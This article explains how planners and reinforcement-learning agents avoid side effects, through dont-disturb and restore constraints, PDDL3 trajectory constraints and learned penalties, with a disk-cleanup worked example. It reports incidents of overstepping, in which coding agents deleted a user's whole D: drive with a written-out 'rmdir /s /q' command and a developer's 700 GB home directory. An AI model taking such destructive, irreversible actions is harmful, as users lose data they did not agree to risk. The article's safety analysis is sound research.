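# Avoiding Side Effects with Planning Constraints or with Learned Penalties

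## What side effects are and two ways to rule them out

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that isn't part of its goal. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as moving a robot's arm or deleting files. Many side effects are harmless and a few are welcome, but negative ones leave someone worse off. Researchers have developed two main ways to prevent negative side effects. In automated planning, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. People can specify in a formal language what must not happen along the way, and the planner rejects every sequence that breaks the rule. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Designers can subtract a penalty from that reward when the agent causes a side effect, so the agent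 learns to cause fewer.

### Why a goal leaves damage open

The usual example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on where the box ends up, it is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot will probably go through the vase even though its program has no fault. An objective that measures one feature of a large environment gives every other feature a weight of zero, and an optimiser will accept major damage to those features for a tiny gain in the one being measured.

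A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a negative reward for knocking it over. But the robot could also short out a socket or gouge the wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. They suggested that the designer should instead have told the robot to do the task within "common-sense constraints on the environment", or perhaps to do it while keeping side effects as small as possible. These instructions differ, though Amodei and colleagues presented them almost as paraphrases. The first rules out some ways of moving the box, however fast they are. Under the second, the robot weighs damage against speed and may do some damage if avoiding it would take too long.

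Some side effects are good, but Amodei and colleagues argue that they are more likely to be bad. The present state of a room or an office partly reflects what people want, so a change made without regard to their wishes is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This argument supports treating side effects as bad by default, but not in every case. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that finishes its job still holding the screwdriver. This may help with the robot's next task but hinder everybody else who needs the tool, so whether the effect is negative depends on whom one asks.

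*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, singles out side effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. It tests for them with a puzzle modelled on the game Sokoban, in which the player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. An action is irreversible in this sense if the agent cannot get back to the earlier state with the actions it has, so pushing the box into a corner counts even though a person could lift it out.

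Some papers use the term more narrowly. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect that the agent's model of the world leaves out. In its example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the designers overlooked the box's effect on the rug. The wider definition also covers the robot whose model includes the vase but whose reward gives it no reason to avoid damaging it.

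### Two deletions, in 2025 and 2026

Agents that run commands on people's computers have since caused real side effects. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes how Tassos M, a Greek photographer, was using Antigravity, Google's platform for programming with AI agents, to build a tool for sorting pictures. On 27 November 2025, the agent tried to clear the project's cache. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026), it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and Tassos could not recover the files, although most were also on another drive. He had switched on a mode that lets the agent execute commands without approval, and accepted some of the blame. Google told The Register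 only that it was aware of the report and was investigating, so the explanation that the command targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder comes from the agent's own messages to Tassos.

This was an irreversible side effect by any definition, but its cause differs from that of the broken vase. The robot breaks the vase because it isn't penalized for doing so. The Antigravity agent seems to have deleted the wrong target, and nothing in the reports suggests that it weighed the photographer's files against an empty cache and judged them worthless. A penalty works through the consequences the agent has learned to expect, so it offers weak protection when the agent is wrong about what an action will do. A rule that another program checks against the command itself, such as "delete nothing outside the project folder", would have stopped this deletion if somebody had written the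 rule and the check had worked.

The check does not always work. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot, annoyed by the temporary files that AI agents kept leaving behind, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script to delete them. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) follows Guillemot's own account. Fable first proposed a program that would check whether an agent was still working before deleting its files, but Guillemot found this too complicated and asked for something simpler. Fable then began an unprompted safety review, which triggered the system's safety classifier twice, and each time the system handed the work to an older model. The last of these, Opus 4.8, noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could lead the script to delete files elsewhere on the machine. It therefore built a tool that was supposed to delete only temporary files, and tested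 it by running it on Guillemot's home directory, expecting it to block the deletion. The tool deleted the directory, about 700 GB, and left the temporary files in place. The lost data included a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

In its safety documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that a simple request like "clean the folder" can involve commands that destroy data. The company had seen its coding models attempt such commands more often when they came across edits that a user had made during the task, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits.

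### An example: freeing disk space

In a clean-up job, an agent that makes no mistakes must free 50 GB of disk space. It earns 10 points for success and loses 1 point for each action. It can take any of three routes to success, or do nothing.

| Route | What the agent does | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletes a 60 GB thesis folder that has no backup | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| B | Copies the thesis folder to tape, then deletes it from the disk | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
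| C | Compresses logs | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| None | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the score deletes the thesis, because making the backup in route B would lower the score by one point and no term in the score would make up for that. The agent knows exactly what the command will remove, so this is the vase problem rather than the Antigravity problem.

### The same job as a planning problem

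Planning researchers describe a job like this with fluents, facts that actions can make true or false. In the classical form that Klassen and colleagues use, known as STRIPS, a planning problem has four parts: a set of fluents F, an initial state I, a set of actions A and a goal G. A state is simply the set of fluents that are true in it, and any fluent missing from the set counts as false. Each action has a list of preconditions, Pre, which must hold before the agent can take it, and two lists of effects: the fluents it makes true, Add, and those it makes false, Del. Taking action *a* in state *s* produces the state

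(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*), provided that Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*.

Applying an action removes the fluents it deletes from the state, inserts those it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state containing every fluent in G.

For the disk, let the initial state be {thesis-on-disk} and the goal {space-free}. Deleting the folder has thesis-on-disk as its precondition, adds space-free and deletes thesis-on-disk. If we ignore the fluents for the logs, route A ends in {space-free}, route B in {space-free, thesis-on-tape} and route C in {space-free, thesis-on-disk}. All three states contain the goal, so all three routes are valid plans, and a planner that looks for the plan that requires the least effort returns route A. The indifference that Amodei and colleagues described follows from the definition of a plan. With 20 fluents there are 2²⁰ possible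 states, and half of them (524,288) satisfy a goal that names one fluent and count as equally good places to stop.

The fluents, actions, preconditions and effects make up the domain model, which is commonly written in a standard language called PDDL. A planner can avoid only the side effects its domain model can express. If no fluent records whether the thesis exists, no constraint can protect it. Klassen and colleagues suggest this as a reason planning researchers overlooked side effects for so long. People usually wrote domain models by hand for one task, and often left out the symbols that would have shown the damage. Classical planning also assumes that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. This makes the agent's effects easy to identify, but the assumption is seldom true of an office or a shared computer.

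### The same job as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP also has states and actions, but the result of an action can depend on chance. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. The solution is a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

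As an MDP, the disk job gives a reward of 10 when 50 GB is free and −1 for each action, and the best policy again deletes the thesis. Doing nothing is a valid policy in the MDP and scores 0, but it doesn't solve the planning problem because it never reaches the goal. If every route to the goal is blocked, the planner reports that no plan exists.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and penalties

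A hard constraint is a condition that every accepted plan must meet. A soft constraint is one that a plan may break, but breaking it worsens the plan's score by a stated amount. In PDDL3, the version of PDDL with constraints on the whole course of a plan, soft constraints are called preferences. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when the agent causes a side effect. Designers usually multiply it by a penalty weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the task.

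Suppose the box-moving robot needs 4 steps to go through the vase and 7 to go round it, and each step costs 1. Under the hard constraint "the vase is intact at the end", the robot goes round, even if the detour takes 700 steps. If there is no way round, it leaves the box where it is. Under a soft constraint that adds a cost of 2 for breaking the vase, going through costs 4 + 2 = 6, which is less than 7, so the robot breaks the vase. If the added cost is 5, going through costs 9, so the robot goes round. A penalty of 5 in the reward has the same result if the direct path is certain to break the vase. If the robot has an even chance of squeezing past, the expected penalty is 2.5 and the direct path has an expected cost of 6.5, so the robot takes the direct path.

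Soft constraints and penalties thus use the same arithmetic, but they tend to differ in what the number is attached to. A soft constraint assigns a number to violating a condition that somebody wrote down. A penalty can do that too, but it can also assign a number to a general measure of change, such as how far the world has moved from a baseline, the state or course of events against which one measures the agent's effects. With such a measure, nobody has to list the vase, but somebody still has to choose the measure and the baseline.

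Both planners and learning agents can be given either constraints or penalties, although much of the literature pairs constraints with planners and penalties with learning. Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni, for example, gave a planner constraints against disturbing things in 1994. But Klassen and colleagues have a planner minimise side effects by penalising them, and Amodei and colleagues, writing about learning agents, mention giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which would amount to a hard limit on a measured quantity.

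### Two meanings of "learned penalty"

The phrase "learned penalty" covers two arrangements. In one, the designer writes a fixed penalty formula in advance, and the agent learns through training only a policy that earns a high reward with the penalty included. Methods that penalise deviation from a baseline work like this.

In the other arrangement, the agent learns the penalty function. Saisubramanian and colleagues do this in three steps. The agent first gathers data on which of its actions have bad side effects, either from a person who approves, corrects or demonstrates behaviour, or by exploring on its own. It then fits a model that predicts the penalty in situations the data did not cover, and plans again with the predicted penalty included. If the robot's description of its state records where the rug is, a person who objects to a few pushes across the rug can teach the robot to avoid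 the rest of it. Amodei and colleagues had proposed a related idea, learning a general penalty from many tasks at once, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both avoid knocking over furniture.

The two approaches use human judgement at different stages and can fail differently. With a fixed formula, people decide beforehand what counts as change, and a poor choice misdirects even an agent that learns perfectly. With a learned penalty function, people judge particular actions, often after the agent has taken them. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. That includes dirtying a rug, but not deleting the only copy of a thesis if the agent has to delete it once to learn that someone objects.

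## Constraints that forbid disturbance or require cleaning up

People can write a constraint before the agent starts work, so the agent doesn't have to destroy something valuable, such as a thesis, to learn that it matters. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out how a planner could obey such constraints. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot obeys human orders unless obeying would injure somebody. Weld and Etzioni considered more ordinary accidents. A robot told to fill a pothole fills it but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that it hasn't backed up.

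*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a program that carried out users' requests with file commands, e-mail and other internet tools. Under certain assumptions, its planner guaranteed that every plan would reach the goal, but it did not guarantee that the plan would avoid causing damage along the way.

Their remedy has two kinds of constraint. A dont-disturb constraint covers things the agent must never damage, and a restore constraint covers things it may disturb if it puts them right by the end. The agent must refuse an order if the only way to carry it out breaks a dont-disturb constraint, but it should carry out an order even if that means breaking a restore constraint.

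### What dont-disturb forbids

Let C be a logical sentence, W₀ the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's *j*-th action. C can contain variables, and a substitution θ replaces them with particular objects, such as one file. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step *j* and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the world on the left. Every instance of C that was true when the agent received its instruction must still be true after each action. If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every possible order must meet this requirement.

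dont-disturb(C) is weaker than requiring C to hold at all times. In Weld and Etzioni's example, C is the condition that Gore's files are read-protected, but one of them, `.plan`, is already readable. If C had to hold at all times, the constraint would be broken before the agent did anything. Under dont-disturb(C), the agent can leave `.plan` as it is but can't make any of the other files readable.

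Dont-disturb constraints can't contradict each other, because they protect only what is already true. Suppose one person tells the agent to keep a door open and another tells it to keep the same door closed. If both conditions must always hold, no plan can satisfy them. If they are dont-disturb constraints, only the one that matches the door's present position applies, and the agent satisfies both by leaving the door alone. An agent can satisfy any number of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing. By contrast, when constraints must hold over a stretch of time, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set of them is consistent. But with enough dont-disturb constraints, doing nothing may be the only way to satisfy them all, which would keep the agent from doing its job.

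Weld and Etzioni give the example dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they interpret as a ban on changing P for any object. Read literally, their definition means this constraint has no effect, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Two separate constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), do what they intended. PUCCINI, a later planner, has a single annotation for this, "hands-off", which according to *Leap Before You Look* prohibits the agent from changing the fluent at all.

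A constraint that protects only the starting state also doesn't cover anything created after the agent receives its order. If a colleague saves a new file while the agent is working, that file is unprotected.

### The planner's test and the four repairs

The planner builds a plan by picking a subgoal and looking for an action that achieves it. Before adding the action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would make the constraint false. Weld and Etzioni call this function *violation*. If an effect makes P false and the constraint protects P ∨ Q ("P or Q"), the constraint fails only if Q is false too:

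violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q.

If the constraint protects only P, the result is True, which means the effect always breaks the constraint. If the constraint doesn't involve P, the result is False and the planner can ignore the constraint. For any result except False, the planner must choose one of four repairs.

The planner can *disavow* the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. For example, an action that makes `.plan` readable does no new damage if `.plan` was readable anyway. But as worded, this rule is too lenient for constraints that contain an "or", such as one requiring each file to be on disk or on tape. Suppose the user wants free disk space and a blank tape. The agent copies the thesis to tape, deletes it from the disk and wipes the tape. The thesis wasn't on tape at the start, so the planner can disavow the conflict caused by wiping the tape, even though the thesis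 is gone. A sound rule would check whether the constraint itself was already false for that file.

The planner can *confront* the conflict if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition. It adds the action and a new subgoal of making that condition false by the time the action runs. A planner whose domain model covered links could have handled one risk in Sebastien Guillemot's clean-up job this way, by removing any link that led out of the temporary folder before deleting files.

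To *evade* the conflict, the planner lets the effect happen but ensures that the condition returned by *violation* is false afterwards. For this it uses regression, which works backwards from what should be true after an action to what must be true before it. Klassen and colleagues give a definition for the STRIPS form of planning. If φ is the set of fluents that should hold after action *a*, the regression of φ through *a* is

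(φ \ Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*), provided that Del(*a*) ∩ φ = ∅.

For φ to hold after the action, the state before it must satisfy the action's preconditions and contain every fluent in φ that the action does not make true. If the action deletes a fluent in φ, then φ cannot hold immediately after it, whatever the earlier state.

If none of these repairs works, the planner must *refuse* the action and look for another way to achieve the subgoal.

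### How the test saves the thesis

For the disk job, Weld and Etzioni's constraint is

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)).

Every file that exists at the start must either remain a file or be on tape. For the thesis, this constraint protects the logical sentence thesis-on-tape ∨ thesis-on-disk.

The planner considers deleting the folder because this would free the space. Deletion also makes thesis-on-disk false, so *violation* returns ¬thesis-on-tape, the condition under which deletion does harm. The planner can't disavow the conflict, because the thesis is on the disk at the start. It also can't confront the conflict, because deletion removes the folder under all conditions.

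Evasion does work. The planner's goal is for thesis-on-tape to be true after the deletion. Deleting the folder doesn't affect that fluent, and the deletion has the precondition thesis-on-disk, so regressing the goal through the deletion gives {thesis-on-tape, thesis-on-disk}. Only thesis-on-disk is true at the start, so the planner adds an action that copies the thesis to tape before the deletion, which is route B.

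If the machine has no tape drive, nothing can make thesis-on-tape true, so the planner rejects the deletion and plans to compress the logs instead (route C). If the logs are too small for that to work, no safe plan exists and the agent should decline the order. With a tape drive, the planner could still reject the deletion and find route C, because the constraint permits both routes and doesn't rank them.

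If written-to-tape(*f*) means only that some copy of the file is on tape, a two-year-old draft would satisfy the constraint, and the planner would delete the current thesis without making a new copy.

An agent can decline an order on these grounds only if its designers separate obeying the rules from reaching the goal. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) does this for robots, defining a plan as goal-reaching if it ends in a goal state and as law-compliant if none of its actions breaks a rule. A plan need not have either property, so the planner can also reason about plans that have only one or neither.

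### What restore requires

For many things, dont-disturb is too strict. An agent that searches compressed mail files has to uncompress them first, and dont-disturb(compressed(*f*)) would forbid the search. Under restore(compressed(*f*)), it can uncompress the files as long as it compresses them again before it finishes. If Wₙ is the world after the last action and G is the goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every substitution θ,

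if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The last clause covers orders that contradict the constraint. If the user asks for an uncompressed file, the agent needn't compress it again. Weld and Etzioni also want the order to take priority when it doesn't mention compression but can't be carried out without leaving a file uncompressed. Their formula makes no exception for this case, so strictly speaking the plan is untidy. The agent carries it out anyway, because the planning algorithm drops any clean-up it can't achieve.

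Suppose the user adds restore(isa(*f*, file)) to the disk job, meaning that every file on the disk at the start should also be there at the end. The three routes then compare as follows.

| Route | Where the thesis ends up | dont-disturb(on tape or a file) | restore(a file) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | Nowhere | Broken | Broken |
| B: copy to tape, then delete | On tape | Satisfied | Broken |
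| C: compress logs | On disk | Satisfied | Satisfied |

### Cleaning up in two phases

The planner handles the two kinds of constraint in separate phases. In the first, it looks for a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, ignoring the restore constraints. In the second, it uses *violation* to compare the effects of each action in that plan with the restore constraints. If an effect disturbs something that was in order at the start, the planner adds a goal to put it right. When an action affects a class of objects, such as every file in a folder, the planner adds a goal for each one that was in order.

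The planner then tries to extend the plan to meet these goals. Clean-up actions can have side effects of their own, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner tests them too. It can add a step to sweep the floor, or catch the crumbs as they fall. If it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

This approach can fail when phase one commits the agent to a mess that phase two can't undo. Suppose the agent can copy files to tape but has no command for copying them back. In phase one, it may choose route B, which reaches the goal and breaks no dont-disturb constraint. In phase two, it adds the goal of having the thesis on the disk, finds no action that achieves this and stops. The thesis stays on tape, although route C would have freed the space without moving the thesis.

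Weld and Etzioni point out that the planner could respond to such a failure by revising phase one, but it might then have to search through every safe way of reaching the goal. They thought the problem would be rare, since most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people design both to be easy to keep in order. They also conjectured that an agent can usually achieve its clean-up goals in any order without undoing those already achieved. If both claims are true, cleaning up adds work only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

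Etzioni and Weld reported that the problem did not arise in the cases they had investigated, but this is weak evidence. They had probably worked through these cases by hand, since they called their safety ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented" in the companion article. The argument from reversibility also does not cover irreversible actions, which do the most serious damage. For those, people need dont-disturb constraints and have to know in advance which things to protect.

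### Why constraints instead of a utility function

Testing an action against a constraint takes little computation. The time is proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of literals in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint. A literal is a simple statement, such as "the file is on tape", or its negation. Testing an action with 6 effects against a constraint with 5 literals takes about 30 comparisons, and testing it against 100 constraints of that size takes about 3,000.

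The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options, which can speed the planner up, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or even to search forever. Weld and Etzioni also mention that *violation* may be overcautious if the planner tests an action before deciding which file it applies to. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner can miss a safe plan.

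Weld and Etzioni considered using a utility function instead of constraints. It would assign a value to each state of the world, which would let the agent compare plans. They accepted that a utility function can express more than their constraints can, but rejected it because of the computation it requires. An agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan to be sure it has found it, whereas an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the constraints can stop at the first one. They also rejected general temporal logic, because proving each action harmless was intractable and the planners that could handle goals about periods of time seemed too slow. PDDL3 later standardized operators for stating conditions on the whole course of a plan.

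This argument concerns computing time, not which plans people would prefer. A planner that stops at the first acceptable plan may choose a slow or wasteful one.

### The limits Weld and Etzioni conceded

The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that every action has exactly the effects in its description, and that nobody else changes anything. The descriptions must also list every change explicitly. If the domain model describes a command as clearing a cache but the command actually erases a drive, as happened to the photographer using Antigravity, the planner checks only the harmless effect and allows the command.

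Later researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. PUCCINI gathers information while it plans and can express both tidiness and hands-off goals. *Leap Before You Look* also considers letting the agent assume a precondition, act and check the assumption afterwards. This saves time when the action is reversible, but is unsafe when it isn't, as with deleting the thesis before checking that it is on tape. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) replied directly to Weld and Etzioni and applied safety constraints to Markov decision processes, where actions can have uncertain results. They defined four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, changed the standard algorithms to enforce them, and proved the modified algorithms correct.

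The definition of dont-disturb compares the world at each step (Wⱼ) with the world at the start, which assumes that nobody else acts. If a user deletes a file while the agent is working, the file is missing from Wⱼ and the agent's plan counts as unsafe, even though the agent did nothing to the file.

Achieving some goals also uses things up. An agent can't make an omelette under a dont-disturb constraint on eggs, and a restore constraint doesn't limit how many it breaks, because the goal takes priority over the constraint. Weld and Etzioni suggested a third kind of constraint, min-consume, which would have the agent use as little of a resource as possible. But to find the plan that uses the fewest eggs, the agent might have to examine every plan, and they had chosen constraints to avoid that search.

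Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. To cover this, Weld and Etzioni considered labeling each constraint with the agent whose actions it governs. A constraint labeled "self" works as before, one labeled "Sam" also makes the agent try to stop Sam from breaking it, and one labeled "everyone" makes the agent watch everybody. They noted that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo something Sam did on purpose or tidy up while Sam is still working. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent. *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system that directs a fleet of robots with AI models, adapts Asimov's laws but omits the clause about inaction, partly because the robots can do so little.

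## Constraints on the whole course of a plan

Constraints in PDDL3, a version of the planning language PDDL, can express an order of events, such as "back the folder up before deleting it", and limit how often something happens, which dont-disturb and restore constraints cannot do. Gerevini and Long presented PDDL3 in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* for the 2006 International Planning Competition. The constraints apply to a plan's trajectory, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that the plan passes through.

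### The operators

The Greek letters in the table stand for conditions on a single state, such as "the thesis is on the disk".

| Operator | What the trajectory must satisfy | A use against side effects |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | Some copy of the thesis exists at all times |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The owner gets a warning at some point |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The server goes offline no more than once |
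| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier state | A tape copy exists before the thesis leaves the disk |
| sometime-after φ ψ | If φ is true in a state, ψ is true in that state or a later one | If the thesis leaves the disk, the owner hears of it |
| at end φ | φ is true in the last state | The firewall is back on when the agent finishes |

In sometime-before, the event that has to come first is written second, so the order is easy to get wrong. At-most-once limits the number of interruptions but not their length, so a server that goes offline once for a week satisfies it. PDDL3 has other operators for deadlines. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, a rover whose energy falls below 5 units must reach its charging point within 10 units of time.

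For the disk job, a user could write two constraints:

```
(:constraints (and
  (always (or (thesis-on-disk) (thesis-on-tape)))
  (sometime-before (not (thesis-on-disk)) (thesis-on-tape))))
```

The operators refer only to states, so a user can't forbid a command by name unless the domain model has a fluent that the command makes true. They also refer only to states the plan visits, so none of them can require that the agent could still undo what it has done. Unlike dont-disturb, the always operator isn't limited to what is true at the start, so a user who wants to protect only the files that are already backed up has to write a separate constraint for each one.

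### Pricing a preference

The two constraints above are hard. To make a constraint soft, the user labels it a preference, gives it a name and includes the name in the plan metric, the formula that the planner tries to minimise. Suppose the user would like the thesis to stay on the disk but could live with a tape copy:

```
(preference thesis-stays (at end (thesis-on-disk)))

(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time) (* 4 (is-violated thesis-stays))))
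```

The term `is-violated` is 1 if the plan breaks the preference and 0 if it doesn't. If each action takes one unit of time, copying the thesis to tape and deleting it (route B) totals 2 + 4 = 6, while compressing the logs (route C) totals 5, so the best plan is to compress the logs. With a weight of 2 instead of 4, route B totals 4 and becomes the best plan. The hard constraints exclude deleting the thesis without a copy, whatever the weight.

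Several preferences can share a name, and `is-violated` counts how many of them the plan breaks. The count therefore depends on where the user puts "for every". In Gerevini and Long's example, tourists should visit Paris. If each tourist has a separate preference, the count is the number of tourists who never get there. If one preference covers all the tourists, the count is 1 however many miss out. With a single preference covering every file on a disk, a plan would get the same penalty for losing one file as for losing ten thousand.

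Gerevini and Long concede that it can be hard to choose a weight that puts a constraint ahead of a cost such as time or fuel. The weight has to exceed the highest cost that any plan could run up, and nobody may know what that is. They suggest putting a ceiling on the cost instead. If T is the plan's total time and C the name of the preference, the metric could be

is-violated(C) + 1 − 1/T.

The part that depends on time stays below 1, so no amount of time saved can make up for breaking C. Route B would score 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5 and route C would score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Even if compressing the logs took 1,000 actions, route C would score only 0.999.

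### Compiling the constraints away

Some planners check trajectory constraints during their search. Compilation instead rewrites the problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) describes TCORE, a compiler for hard constraints that involve no numbers.

TCORE treats constraints differently depending on whether later actions can repair a violation. No later action can repair a violation of an always, at-most-once or sometime-before constraint, so TCORE adds preconditions to actions that prevent the planner from taking a step that would cause one. A sometime or sometime-after constraint that is unsatisfied at some point in the plan can still be satisfied later. TCORE uses an added fluent to track whether the constraint is currently satisfied, and the goal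 requires that it is satisfied when the plan ends.

To find out which actions matter, TCORE works backwards from each action's result by regression, in a version that also handles "or", "not" and effects that occur only under some condition. For an action *a*, it replaces each fluent *f* in the constraint with

Γ_f(*a*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(*a*)),

where Γ_f(*a*) is the condition under which *a* makes *f* true and Γ_¬f(*a*) the condition under which *a* makes it false. In words, *f* will be true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it is true already and the action leaves it alone.

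Suppose the agent can copy the thesis to tape, delete it from the disk and wipe the tape. Under the always constraint, thesis-on-disk ∨ thesis-on-tape must hold after every action. Deletion makes thesis-on-disk false in all cases and doesn't affect the tape, so regressing the condition through the deletion gives

False ∨ thesis-on-tape = thesis-on-tape.

TCORE adds thesis-on-tape to the preconditions of deletion. By the same calculation, wiping the tape is safe only if thesis-on-disk is true, so TCORE adds that to the preconditions of wiping. For copying, the result is True, so TCORE leaves the action unchanged. The constraint needs no extra fluent, because the current state contains everything the planner has to check.

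The sometime-before constraint does need a new fluent, because the current state doesn't show whether the thesis was ever on tape. TCORE adds one, here called seen-tape, which is false at the start. Copying now also makes seen-tape true, and deletion has it as a new precondition. Wiping the tape doesn't affect whether the thesis is on the disk, so it gets no new precondition. Once seen-tape is true, no action makes it false.

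| Action | Original precondition | Added for always | Added for sometime-before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to tape | thesis-on-disk | Nothing | New effect: seen-tape |
| Delete from disk | thesis-on-disk | thesis-on-tape | Precondition: seen-tape |
| Wipe tape | thesis-on-tape | thesis-on-disk | Nothing |

Either constraint prevents the planner from starting by deleting the thesis, but they differ in which other plans they allow. If the user had written only sometime-before, the agent could copy the thesis to tape, delete it from the disk and then wipe the tape, destroying the thesis without breaking the constraint. The always constraint rules this out. However, always would allow a single action that moves the thesis from disk to tape. Sometime-before would forbid that action, because the tape copy must exist in an earlier state than the one in which the thesis is gone from the disk.

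Some constraints create a requirement that the plan can meet later, such as "if the thesis leaves the disk, the owner hears of it then or later". To enforce this one, TCORE adds a fluent, hold, which starts out true. Deleting the thesis makes hold false if the owner doesn't know yet, and telling the owner makes it true again. TCORE also adds hold to the goal, so a plan that deletes the thesis isn't valid if it ends with the owner still unaware.

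Planning with soft constraints requires a way to penalise violations. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) adds a fluent for each preference that records whether the plan has violated it. After the last real action, the planner must take one of two artificial actions for each preference. "Collect" has zero cost and is available only if the plan satisfied the preference. "Forgo" has a cost equal to the preference's weight and is available only if the plan violated it. A planner that minimises total action cost will then take the preferences into account, even if it has no built-in support for them.

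Percassi and Gerevini tested this on 100 competition problems. They scored each plan by dividing the lowest known cost for the problem by the plan's cost, so the maximum total was 100. The best ordinary planner using their compiler scored 78.5, while LPRPG-P, a planner with built-in support for preferences, scored 69.8. LPRPG-P did much better in a purchasing domain where most of the cost came from preferences about the final state.

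### How well the compilers work

Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems from five competition domains, with half an hour for each. The original problems had only preferences, so they collected plans from other planners and turned the preferences that each plan satisfied into hard constraints. TCORE, paired with LAMA, a standard planner, solved 311 problems. The next best compiler, which first translates each constraint into an automaton (a small state machine that tracks it), solved 235. The best planner with built-in support for constraints solved 228.

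These figures measure how often a planner finds a plan under many constraints, not how much damage the constraints prevent. Every problem had a known solution, so the test didn't show what the planners do when no acceptable plan exists.

Weld and Etzioni had thought that searching for the best plan would take too much computation. In *Planning with PDDL3 Qualitative Constraints for Cost-Optimal Solutions Through Compilation*, Bonassi, Scala and Gerevini tried the same 416 problems with two planners that must return an optimal plan. TCORE solved 277 with one planner, only 34 fewer than before, and 140 with the other. Finding optimal plans under constraints can therefore be practical, but this depends heavily on the planner.

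TCORE's main weakness is that it has to ground the problem first, which means listing every action for every combination of objects. An action that moves one of 100 files to one of 50 folders becomes 5,000 actions. In the purchasing domain, TCORE often couldn't finish grounding and solved 22 of 98 problems. The automaton-based compiler, which doesn't ground the problem before compiling, solved 58.

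*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that avoid grounding. LiftedTCORE applies regression to the general form of an action, such as "move file *f* to folder *d*". LCC doesn't use regression and adds the same preconditions to every action. It detects a violation one step late, so the planner can take the action that breaks a constraint but no action after it. Every plan has to end with a special finishing action, so a plan that breaks a constraint cannot be completed.

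On 280 new problems from seven domains, LCC and LiftedTCORE produced compiled versions with 7 or 8 actions on average, compared with about 21,000 for TCORE. LCC took about 0.003 seconds to compile a problem and TCORE about 5 seconds. But LAMA solved almost the same number of problems with each compiler: 246 with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. LAMA grounds the problem before searching, so a compiler that avoids grounding only postpones that work.

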